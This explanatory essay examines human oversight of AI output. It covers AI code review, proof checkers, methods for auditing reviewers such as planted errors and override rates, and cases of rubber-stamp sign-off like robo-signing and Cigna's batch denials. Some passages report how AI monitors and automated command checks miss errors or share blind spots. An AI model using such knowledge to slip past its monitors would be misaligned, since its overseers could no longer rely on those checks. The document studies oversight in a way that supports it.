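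In ordinary practice, reviewers may also have information the system lacks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which specialists' notes were similar whether or not a chatbot had helped prepare the consultation. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the specialists didn't just adopt the chatbot's assessments. Seeing the patient in person may have helped them form their own view. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot and the specialists usually agreed, and nobody planted errors to test whether the specialists would catch them.

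Making review easier is not enough to make it accurate. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right.

### What a second model adds

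All these reviewers could, in principle, have checked the output themselves. Often a reviewer can't, because she lacks the expertise or has too much to read. Many software projects already use a second AI system as the reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted reviews of AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) in popular projects. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 7,625, humans alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. Some people may have looked at the code without leaving a comment.

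AI reviewers can find bugs that people miss. The best one tested in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) caught 79.6% of the bugs that humans had found before accepting a change, and 64.2% of those that humans had found only afterwards, when the code was already in the project and possibly in use. The test did not cover bugs that no human ever found.

In a harder test, Shen and colleagues asked three Claude models to review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. Even at their most careful setting, the models accepted 45% to 51% of those 55. Two of the three researchers work for a firm that makes a tool for AI code review, so they had no obvious reason to make such review look bad. But the stricter tests may be unfair, because for 32 of the 55 changes, the original request may not have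 required what the failed test checked.

Taken at face value, these results mean that a human learns much more from a rejection than from an approval. About 17% of Django changes that pass the usual tests fail the stricter ones. With all the models and settings pooled, an approval would lower the chance that a change is wrong to about 11%, and a rejection would raise it to about 49%.

A rejection is also more useful if it includes a reason. Most of the models' correct rejections named the actual defect. With only "reject", a human has to decide whether to trust the second model, but "this fails when the list is empty" gives her something to test. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. If she can't check the critique, she may just defer to the second model.

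#### When both checks miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers each miss 45% of wrong outputs. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 20% of those outputs will get past both. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second review catches nothing new and the figure stays at 45%.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human inspection, accepts that a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code may have the same blind spots. It recommends using different models and training them to indicate uncertainty. A model can still be useful for checking its own work. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to review 89 insecure pieces of their own code recognised 70 as insecure. Because the 89 included no secure code, this doesn't show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

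Adding more reviewers doesn't guarantee independence. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to find fault, unanimously endorsed a report of a nonexistent security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The paper also notes that a single practical test, rather than better argument between agents, resolved its most instructive failure. Running the software can reveal errors that reviewers miss because they share the same assumptions.

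People and machines can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six (5%) of them. They caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked. If both had reviewed every command, their combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely above the check's 89.0% alone. A human reviewer adds most when she looks for different errors or uses different evidence than the machine does.

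### What a proof checker settles

Proof checkers such as Lean are much more reliable than a second opinion. A person or AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks whether every step follows from the rules, definitions and earlier results. If one step fails, the program rejects the proof, no matter how persuasive it is.

If the checker accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but it may not be the statement somebody wanted to prove. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to write a program that sorts a list of patients by age and prove it correct. The formal statement requires only that the ages in the output go from lowest to highest. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The proof would be valid, but the statement should also have required the output to contain the same patients as the input.

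Definitions can cause less obvious problems. In Lean, the natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. If a bank stored a customer's balance as a natural number, it could prove that the balance never fell below zero, however much the customer withdrew. That would sound reassuring in English, but it would mean almost nothing, because it would be true of any balance stored this way.

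A person therefore has to read the statement, look up the definitions it depends on and check what the proof assumes. She can also try the statement on simple cases, such as a list with two patients. This may be far less work than checking the proof, since a short statement can have a proof thousands of lines long. But she has to understand the subject, and an error can be as hard to spot in a long chain of unfamiliar definitions as in a long proof.

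When a proof concerns the physical world, someone also has to check the facts. Lean could confirm that Ruth's load limit follows from the formula and the beam sizes, but it could not detect rot in the beams or errors in measuring them.

### Whether a person who relies on tools still oversees

Someone who relies on a tool can still be an overseer if she can notice a wrong output with its help and stop it. Relying on a tape measure wouldn't disqualify Ruth. A mathematician oversees a result if she lets Lean check the steps, compares the formal statement with the theorem, and withholds the paper if they differ. If she signs once Lean accepts the file, without reading the statement, she is in the same position as the clerk who presses "Reject" when a red light comes on.

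A second model's approval is weak evidence, so the human reviewer still has work to do. She needs to know what kinds of error that model tends to miss and have her own way to look for them, such as running a test or checking an original record. If she can't, and accepts whatever the two models agree on, her approval adds nothing to theirs. Someone else may still be overseeing the system by measuring how often the models fail and deciding what the models may approve.

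Similarly, someone who uses Claude Code with the automated check isn't overseeing each command just because the check exists. She no longer approves the commands herself, though judging by the experiment she may be safer that way. She could oversee the agent as Baum and colleagues propose, by setting rules in advance and inspecting the results. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

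## How to detect cosmetic review

Suppose Ruth's firm uses AI to answer building owners' safety questions. Every working day the system drafts 400 replies of about 300 words each, and Ruth has to approve each one before it goes out. The firm tells its regulator that a qualified surveyor reviews every reply. To test that claim, an auditor must find out whether Ruth would have stopped a wrong reply. Her approvals can't show this, because a cosmetic review leaves the same record as a genuine one.

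Most empirical work on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Airports have much longer experience of testing reviewers on the job, and auditors can borrow their methods. It makes sense to start with checks that need only existing records, since any of them may disprove the claim that the review was genuine and make the rest unnecessary.

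### Whether the work fits into the day

Ruth's 400 replies contain 120,000 words. At 240 words a minute, she would need 8.3 hours just to read them. She works eight hours, so she can't be reading them all, let alone checking them.

A realistic limit is much lower. If comparing a reply with the building's file takes two minutes, each review takes 195 seconds in total. Ruth could review about 110 replies in six hours of uninterrupted work, so the firm would need four people.

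The auditor should measure the checking time where possible. *AgentHop* (2026), which describes a set of test questions about scientific papers, reports that people took a median of 88 seconds to verify each question and answer. The paper translates this into 30 to 40 checks an hour at full concentration, with the help of an AI-prepared guide. At that pace, 400 checks would take 10 to 13 hours. Ruth's task is different, so the best comparison would be the time a few competent surveyors take to carefully review a sample of the firm's replies.

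This arithmetic can disprove a claim of review but can't confirm one. If the firm cut the workload to 100 replies, Ruth would have time to review them, but she might still click through them in ten minutes. A firm can also make the figures fit by naming reviewers who hardly review anything, which the auditor can detect by counting approvals per account. The firm may instead say that Ruth checks only the load limits. That could well be true, but then the firm should tell the regulator so, rather than saying that she reviews replies.

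Managers may not notice the problem because skipping checks looks like efficiency. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One spends 34 minutes on it and corrects two wrong figures, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. In an experiment, Lijo also had an AI model review AI-written briefs. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

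### What the override rate leaves out

A reviewer's override rate doesn't show what share of the errors she catches. Suppose Ruth reviews 1,000 replies, 20 of which are wrong, and overrides ten, a rate of 1%. If all ten were wrong, she caught half the errors, but if she picked the ten at random, she would catch only 1% of the errors on average.

What an override rate of zero suggests about a reviewer depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose Ruth approves 200 replies in a row. If 2% of replies are wrong and she catches 80% of those, she should override 1.6% of replies. She would then have only about a 4% chance of overriding none of the 200, so the auditor would have good reason to be suspicious. If only 0.1% of replies are wrong, she would have about an 85% chance of overriding none, even if she reviewed them just as carefully.

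The firm therefore has an incentive to say that its system hardly ever makes mistakes. Lijo gives a rule for testing this claim. If independent checks of *n* outputs find no errors, one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean checks, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Ruth's own approvals don't count as checks, because the auditor is trying to establish how reliable they are.

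Not checking is sometimes rational. In Lijo's example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error in a draft that has one. An error takes ten minutes to repair if she finds it and creates 600 minutes of work if she doesn't. Checking therefore takes more time than it saves if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. A firm in that position could reasonably stop reviewing, as long as it also stopped saying that a surveyor reviews every reply.

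The software can affect the override rate too. In *SimClinician* (2025), a test system for psychologists working with AI, confirming the AI's recommendation takes one click, but overriding it requires a short attestation, meant to discourage impulsive changes. It could also deter a tired reviewer from acting on a doubt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement. That would make the effort more equal, though reviewers could start pasting the same sentence into every approval. The auditor should try an override herself to see how much effort it takes.

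If the firm rewards overrides, Ruth can produce them by rejecting a few good replies each day. The auditor should therefore compare each overridden reply with the building's file and count only the overrides that corrected a real error. That count still leaves out the errors Ruth approved. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for a sample of AI outputs, whether and how a person reviewed each one, what defects later came to light, how serious they were and how long they took to find. Ruth's firm could keep similar records, using complaints and corrections to identify defects, but it would still miss errors that nobody discovered, such as a wrong load limit sent to an owner.

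### Reading the activity log

Most review software records when someone opens an item and when they approve it. If a reviewer approves a 300-word reply four seconds after opening it, that is strong evidence that they didn't read it, but longer times are harder to interpret.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers wear smart glasses and a watch while supervising a coding agent, and logged every keystroke and cursor movement. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement didn't distinguish the two groups of tasks. When programmers fixed a defect, they spent a larger share of their time not typing (62%, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An auditor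 who took heavy typing and cursor activity as a sign of diligence could therefore misjudge who was careful.

Comparing a reviewer's times with each other may be more revealing. Ruth should need longer to review a reply about a corroded steel frame than one about opening hours. If she spends six seconds on each, she apparently isn't adjusting her review to the complexity of the reply.

Trends in reviewer comments can also help detect cosmetic review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed code review at one company and found that the share of changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without any comment stayed at around 50%. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the decline doesn't prove that any particular review was cosmetic, but an auditor could use it to decide which period to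 examine more closely.

Logs are easy to game. Ruth can leave each reply open while she makes coffee, or have a simple script scroll through it. Logs can also mislead when nobody is gaming them. If a reply stayed open for 40 minutes, she may only have gone to lunch. *AgentHop* reports a long tail of such times, and its figure of 88 seconds comes from the checks left after the researchers excluded time when people weren't working.

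The log should also record which model version made each recommendation and what confidence score the reviewer saw, two of the details listed in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*. Without them, an auditor can't reconstruct the case well enough to ask about it.

### Asking the reviewer to explain a decision

The auditor can choose a few replies that Ruth approved that morning, hand her the building files and ask how she would verify each load limit. The auditor should select both the surveyor and the replies, because the firm might otherwise offer its most articulate surveyor and its simplest cases.

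Asking Ruth whether she was careful is no use. In the experiment with the coding agent, programmers rated their confidence in 43 solutions that still contained a silent defect, and they gave 34 of them four or five out of five. Questions with answers in the file work better, such as which drawing gives the size of the beams, or what limit would have made her reject this reply. If Ruth doesn't know that the firm has drawings, she can't have compared the reply with them.

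Nobody who approves hundreds of replies a day will remember each one, so failing to recall a case isn't evidence of anything. The auditor should ask Ruth to repeat the check instead. This tests whether she can do the check, but not whether she did it that morning. She could work out the explanation afterwards, as an author might study an AI-generated proof before recording a video for STOC. Notes written during the review make it harder to rely on a later explanation, especially if they mention something specific, such as a beam size that differs between two drawings.

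A firm can also coach its reviewers to answer questions that an auditor repeats each year, so it's better to base the questions on details of the particular reply they reviewed. Some careful reviewers explain themselves badly, so a reviewer like Ruth should be free to answer by pointing to the right line in a drawing.

### Having someone else review the same outputs

Another surveyor can review a sample of the same replies without knowing what Ruth decided, which is the EDPS's parallel check.

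A high rate of agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence that they are reviewing carefully. If each rejects 2% of replies at random, they will agree about 96% of the time, because both approve almost everything. An auditor needs to compare the replies each reviewer rejected.

A second review can give a rough estimate of how many errors Ruth missed. Suppose she overrode ten of 1,000 replies, correctly each time, and a second surveyor finds two errors among 200 of the 990 she approved. That suggests about ten errors in all the approved replies, so Ruth caught around half. The second surveyor would have spent nearly 11 hours on this review, but the estimate would still be imprecise because it is based on only two errors. With 95% confidence, Ruth missed between two and 35 errors, which puts her catch rate between 22% and 83%.

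If both people review the same batch, the auditor can use a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Say Ruth finds 12 errors and her colleague finds 10, including 6 that Ruth also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 probably got past both.

The estimate assumes that an error one person misses is no harder than average for the other to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows how that assumption can fail. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93 because different systems found different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Surveyors may have the same weakness, since a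 missing warning leaves nothing on the page to look wrong. A list of what each kind of reply must contain would help the second reviewer notice what is missing.

This check stops working if the second reviewer learns what the first one decided. Colleagues can also agree, openly or not, to go easy on each other. Two people who rely on the same AI summary of the building file are not really independent either. An outside reviewer avoids the first two problems but costs more.

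### Planting errors and counting the catches

If the auditor plants errors among the real outputs, she knows where they are and can calculate the reviewer's catch rate without waiting for rare natural errors or finding them all herself.

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, a system that inserts a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item into the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests the technique as a model for keeping people alert when they oversee automated decisions.

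Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million inserted threat images and 728 screeners. They compared these with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners caught 79% of the real items. Those who spotted more of the inserted images also did better in the covert tests, so spotting inserted images reflects some real detection skill. But screeners caught a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items. A reviewer's catch rate for seeded errors is therefore likely to overstate their catch rate for real ones.

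#### Twelve out of forty

Suppose the auditor plants 40 wrong load limits over several days and Ruth catches 12. Her catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%. Her review isn't wholly cosmetic, because someone who approved everything would have caught none. But it is nowhere near good enough for load limits, since even at the top of the interval she would miss more than half of the errors.

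The auditor still needs to know how many correct replies Ruth rejects. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured both missed errors and false alarms by giving AI reviewers 45 copies of papers with planted errors and 15 clean ones in each of two fields. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends combining the catch rate and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs rejected) into *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory. It converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, then subtracts the false-alarm position from the catch position. A score of zero means the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. The table compares Ruth with two invented colleagues.

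| Reviewer | Wrong replies rejected | Correct replies rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% | 2% | 1.5 |
| Sam | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Lena | 80% | 60% | 0.6 |

Sam catches as many errors as Ruth, but only because he rejects nearly a third of all replies. His review is cosmetic, since he is as likely to reject a correct reply as a wrong one. Lena catches the most errors but also delays most of the correct replies. She is worse than Ruth at telling correct replies from wrong ones, but the firm might still prefer her if a missed error could make a balcony collapse and a false alarm wastes ten minutes.

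The formula fails when a reviewer catches every seed or none, which happens often in small tests. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of seeds. A reviewer who catches all five seeds then scores 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

The number of seeds the auditor needs depends on what she wants to know. Ten would usually separate someone who clicks through everything from a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, because that reviewer would almost never catch fewer than three. Ranking competent people is much harder. At the airport, it took an average of 125 images per screener in half a year to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 if a result has consequences for an individual, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. The numbers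 would differ for surveyors, but four seeds would be too few to justify dismissing one.

Running the test under two sets of instructions can also help. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement of AI output in science, compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit. If Ruth's catch rate rose from 30% to 80% when the auditor asked her to look for errors, she would evidently have the skill, and the firm should look at her workload. If it stayed at 30%, she might need training or better access to the files.

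#### Making the seeds realistic

A planted error is useful only if the reviewer has to find it the way she would find a real one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied items that looked artificial when inserted into X-ray images, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt were all lined up. Poor alignment affected almost one image in six and made the item easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without it, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of the images instead of 11.7%. They found no such effect when an item seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe.

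That distortion is small, but it may be larger in text. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to plant contradictions in scientific papers. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of these contradictions didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. AI reviewers did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones.

The best source of seeded errors is probably the firm's own past errors, particularly those found late. The auditor takes a reply that an expert has independently confirmed, keeps a clean copy and changes one thing, such as the load limit. In a few replies, the change should be a deletion, given Litvak's results. She learns little from a seed that every reviewer catches, and one that everyone misses may be impossible to find from the information they have.

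#### Stopping reviewers from learning the seeds

At the airport in Buser's study, the average catch rate rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled or started to recognise the images, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images once the average catch rate approaches 90%.

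People can also warn each other about tests. Local staff used to run the US Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) own covert tests of airport screeners. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), says that earlier pass rates had probably overstated performance. The TSA suspected that local staff had failed to keep the tests secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted described difficulty finding testers whom screeners didn't know. A firm that tests its own reviewers has the same problem and also benefits from good results, so an outsider should choose the seeds and the timing.

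The auditor also has to confirm that the tests took place. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no image-projection results in 2013. The TSA explained that it had switched the feature off on some new machines because of software problems, and that some older machines couldn't upload their results.

A short test can also change the behaviour it measures. In Dissanayake's experiment, programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious error makes people alert for a very short time. If Ruth catches an obvious seeded error, her results for the next hour may be unusually good. A few seeded errors spread over several months would measure her reviewing more fairly than forty in a week.

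#### Keeping seeds out of live decisions

If Ruth misses a seeded error in a load limit, the software must not send it to the owner. The firm should place the error in a copy, mark the copy in a register that reviewers can't see, and block the release of every marked item. Someone should test that block before the firm seeds the first error.

The original reply then needs its own review, because Ruth's decision about the seeded copy doesn't cover it and it might contain a natural error. For decisions about people, the auditor should invent a case, so that nobody is harmed if Ruth wrongly rejects the applicant. Changing Tom's score to see whether she notices could delay his interview or lead to him not getting one.

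Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues cite a warning that screeners who see threats only as test images may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no fictional item. When Ruth rejects a reply that wasn't a test, the feedback should therefore include an instruction to investigate further.

### Recording a judgment before the machine's answer

The most demanding check requires changing the review itself. If Ruth scores Tom's application before she sees the system's score of 31, as the EDPS suggests for decisions that aren't urgent, the firm can measure how much that score changes her assessment.

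For numerical judgments, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between her first answer and the advice. If Ruth first gives Tom 60 and settles on 35 after seeing the system's 31, she has moved 25 of a possible 29 points, so her weight of advice is 0.86. Zero means she ignored the system, and one means she adopted its answer. The measure is undefined if her first score matches the system's.

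In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI estimate shown. Their estimates improved overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct first judgment after seeing wrong AI advice. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own, and more when time was short.

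No particular weight on the AI's advice proves that a review is cosmetic. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is generally rational to give advice a weight of about a half if it is sound and independent. Someone who moves a long way towards good advice may be using it well. The auditor should be more concerned if Ruth moves just as far towards obviously wrong scores, and can test this by planting some among the scores Ruth reviews.

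Recording a reviewer's confidence is also useful. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people gave their own answers before seeing an AI's. In the 206 cases where the two differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence had been lowest and 36% when it had been highest. It is sensible to drop a guess, but if Ruth repeatedly drops judgments she was sure of and can't say what changed her mind, she is probably deferring to the system.

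This method suits scores, diagnoses and yes-or-no decisions. It works less well for long texts, since Ruth can't write her own version of every reply. She could, however, note the load limit she expects before she sees the draft. The method also takes time on every case where the firm uses it. Reviewers can get around it by entering "50" for everyone or by looking up the machine's answer in another window. An auditor can spot the first because the scores don't vary. She can detect the second by changing the machine's answer for some invented cases and checking whether the supposedly independent judgments change too.

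### Protecting careful reviewers from false accusations

An expert may approve a reply in 20 seconds because she knows exactly which number to check, so treating speed as proof of negligence would penalize her for her skill. A speed alert can also flag more careful reviewers than careless ones. Suppose a firm has 200 reviewers, ten of whom approve everything without checking it. If the alert catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190, it flags 28 people, 19 of whom are doing their work properly.

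An alert like this is still an easy way to decide whom to test. Giving each of the 28 people ten realistic seeds would clear most of the fast experts and expose the people who approve everything. The results should go first to whoever sets the workload. If the whole team misses most of the seeds, the job is a more likely cause than the reviewers' character. Punishing individual misses would also encourage people to copy Lena and reject anything doubtful.

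Monitoring intrudes on reviewers' privacy even when it leads to no accusation. Detailed logs reveal when they take breaks, how fast they work and perhaps when they are unwell. The more intrusive methods don't seem useful enough to justify this. In the study with smart glasses, eye movements didn't reliably indicate whether a programmer would fix a defect, and heart and breathing data didn't distinguish the outcomes at all. The firm could have learned more from the seeded defects and the time each review took.

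Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, though not when or where. The screeners in Buser's study knew about the inserted images, and the tests still distinguished better screeners from worse ones. The firm should also decide in advance who can see individual results, how long it will keep them and what it may use them for. Because the log is meant to protect building owners, the firm shouldn't use it in an unrelated dispute with Ruth, such as one about her lunch breaks.

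### What the organisation should have on file

The UK's data protection regulator sets out what it looks for in its AI audit toolkit. Under ICO's *Human review*, an organisation should be able to produce:

- a test plan with its criteria, sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance;
- a log of every time a reviewer overrode the system, with reasons;
- records of review decisions, including what the reviewer considered;
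- evidence of reviewers' qualifications, training and manageable caseloads;
- job descriptions and reporting lines that show reviewers are independent and can influence senior decisions;
- reports of test results to senior management.

If an outside company does the reviewing, the organisation should check that the reviews happen at the right stage and as instructed. It also needs a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions, for example when it discovers a "rogue" reviewer. Ruth's firm would need to be able to find every reply a particular person approved between two dates.

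An auditor can use these documents for the easier checks, taking the capacity figures from the caseload records and comparing cases in the override log with the files. But the test plan's target accuracy and tolerance concern the AI system's errors, so a firm could have an excellent plan and still not know how many of those errors its reviewers catch.

The ICO's toolkit suggests "mystery shopping", in which someone supplies deliberately misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. This is close to seeding an error, but the toolkit lists it as an option to consider, not as a way to meet the regulator's expectations. An auditor should still ask for the results. If the firm has never run such a test, she can run one herself by planting ten wrong load limits.

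## How sign-off shifts responsibility, and how to discourage it

If Ruth misses most of the planted errors, her firm may conclude that Ruth is the problem. But the firm chose the AI system, gave her 400 replies a day and decided what would happen if she did nothing. Her sign-off can hide all of this, in four steps:

1. **The firm sets the conditions.** It picks the system, the quota and the default. At Ruth's firm, approving a reply takes one click and rejecting it requires a written reason.
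2. **Ruth signs.** The record shows her name, the time and the reply she approved. It doesn't show how many others she had to approve that day.
3. **Someone gets hurt.** By then the reply may be months old, and Ruth can't remember it.
4. **The firm points to the signature.** It tells the injured client that Ruth approved the reply, which makes the error look like her personal lapse. It tells the regulator that a qualified surveyor reviews every reply, which makes the firm look careful.

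Both statements could be fair if Ruth had enough time to check each reply and carelessly skipped this one. At 400 replies a day, both are misleading, because the firm had arranged the work so that nobody could check every reply. An auditor who suspects this should request the firm's statement to its regulator and Ruth's disciplinary file, and compare the two.

### Moral crumple zones and agency laundering

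*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. Elish writes that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally" (quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry).

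*Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column about the idea, lists the safety driver of an Uber test car among Elish's examples. The car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers, and Uber had given her the job of watching a car that rarely needed her to intervene.

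In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham focus more on what the people in charge do. They define agency laundering as obscuring one's own moral responsibility by having a technology or process take some action and letting it keep others from demanding an account. They apply the idea to Facebook's advertising suggestions, Uber's interface for drivers, teacher scoring and risk assessment in criminal sentencing.

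Suppose Tom asks why he didn't get an interview, and Ruth's firm replies that the system gave him 31 points. The firm has laundered its agency by attributing the decision to the system, although the firm chose both the system and the cut-off. No person has taken the blame. Now suppose the firm sincerely believed that Ruth could check 400 replies a day, and dismisses her after the balcony collapses. She has become a crumple zone because she takes the blame, although the firm wasn't trying to hide anything. Responsibility laundering, as defined earlier, combines elements of both, because the firm uses a person's signature to hide its own part in the decision.

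The difference affects what an auditor needs to prove. To show that Ruth is in a crumple zone, the auditor only needs to compare the blame she received with the control she had. To accuse the firm of laundering, the auditor also needs evidence of how the firm used her signature to avoid accounting for its own choices.

### Ten thousand affidavits a month

Responsibility laundering can happen without AI. In many US states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must give a court an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the loan records. When foreclosures rose sharply after 2007, mortgage companies had employees sign these affidavits in bulk, which became known as robo-signing.

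An employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage testified in depositions in 2009 and 2010 that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month, or about one per working minute. He swore that he knew the records but had not checked them, and he signed without a notary present, although the documents said one was. In one of these cases, a Maine court found that the affidavit had been submitted in bad faith, set aside its ruling for the lender and awarded the borrower her legal costs.

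Several large lenders suspended foreclosures in late 2010. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement also covered other misconduct, and much of its value was in reduced debts and cheaper loans for borrowers rather than cash. The president of DocX, which produced mortgage documents with forged signatures, received a five-year prison sentence in 2013.

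The lenders' main defence was that most of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments. That may well have been true, but the affidavits were supposed to help courts identify the borrowers who hadn't, and a person signing one a minute would sign whether or not the borrower was behind.

### Cigna's batch denials

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, had signed the denial letter. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023, after a joint investigation, that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Even if she had spent 160 hours that month on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

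Cigna's PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it, and flagged any mismatch. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

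Cost helps explain why the reviews were so fast. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A proper review by a doctor would probably have cost more than that.

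Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and could rely on policies that already reflected the medical evidence.

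This defence is partly reasonable, because if a policy covers a test for only six conditions, checking that a claim lists none of them may take very little time. But such a check can miss a good reason for the test, as it did in van Terheyden's case. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

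Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023, arguing in part that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, because they used the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that even if Cigna had discretion to interpret the plans, it could not read them as letting an algorithm decide whenever a medical director "pushes the button".

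This is one of the clearest judicial statements that a sign-off is not a decision. But the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to assume that the patients' account was true. He dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six patients couldn't pursue the remaining claims, which were that Cigna had breached its duties as the plans' administrator and, for some of the patients, had violated California's law on unfair competition.

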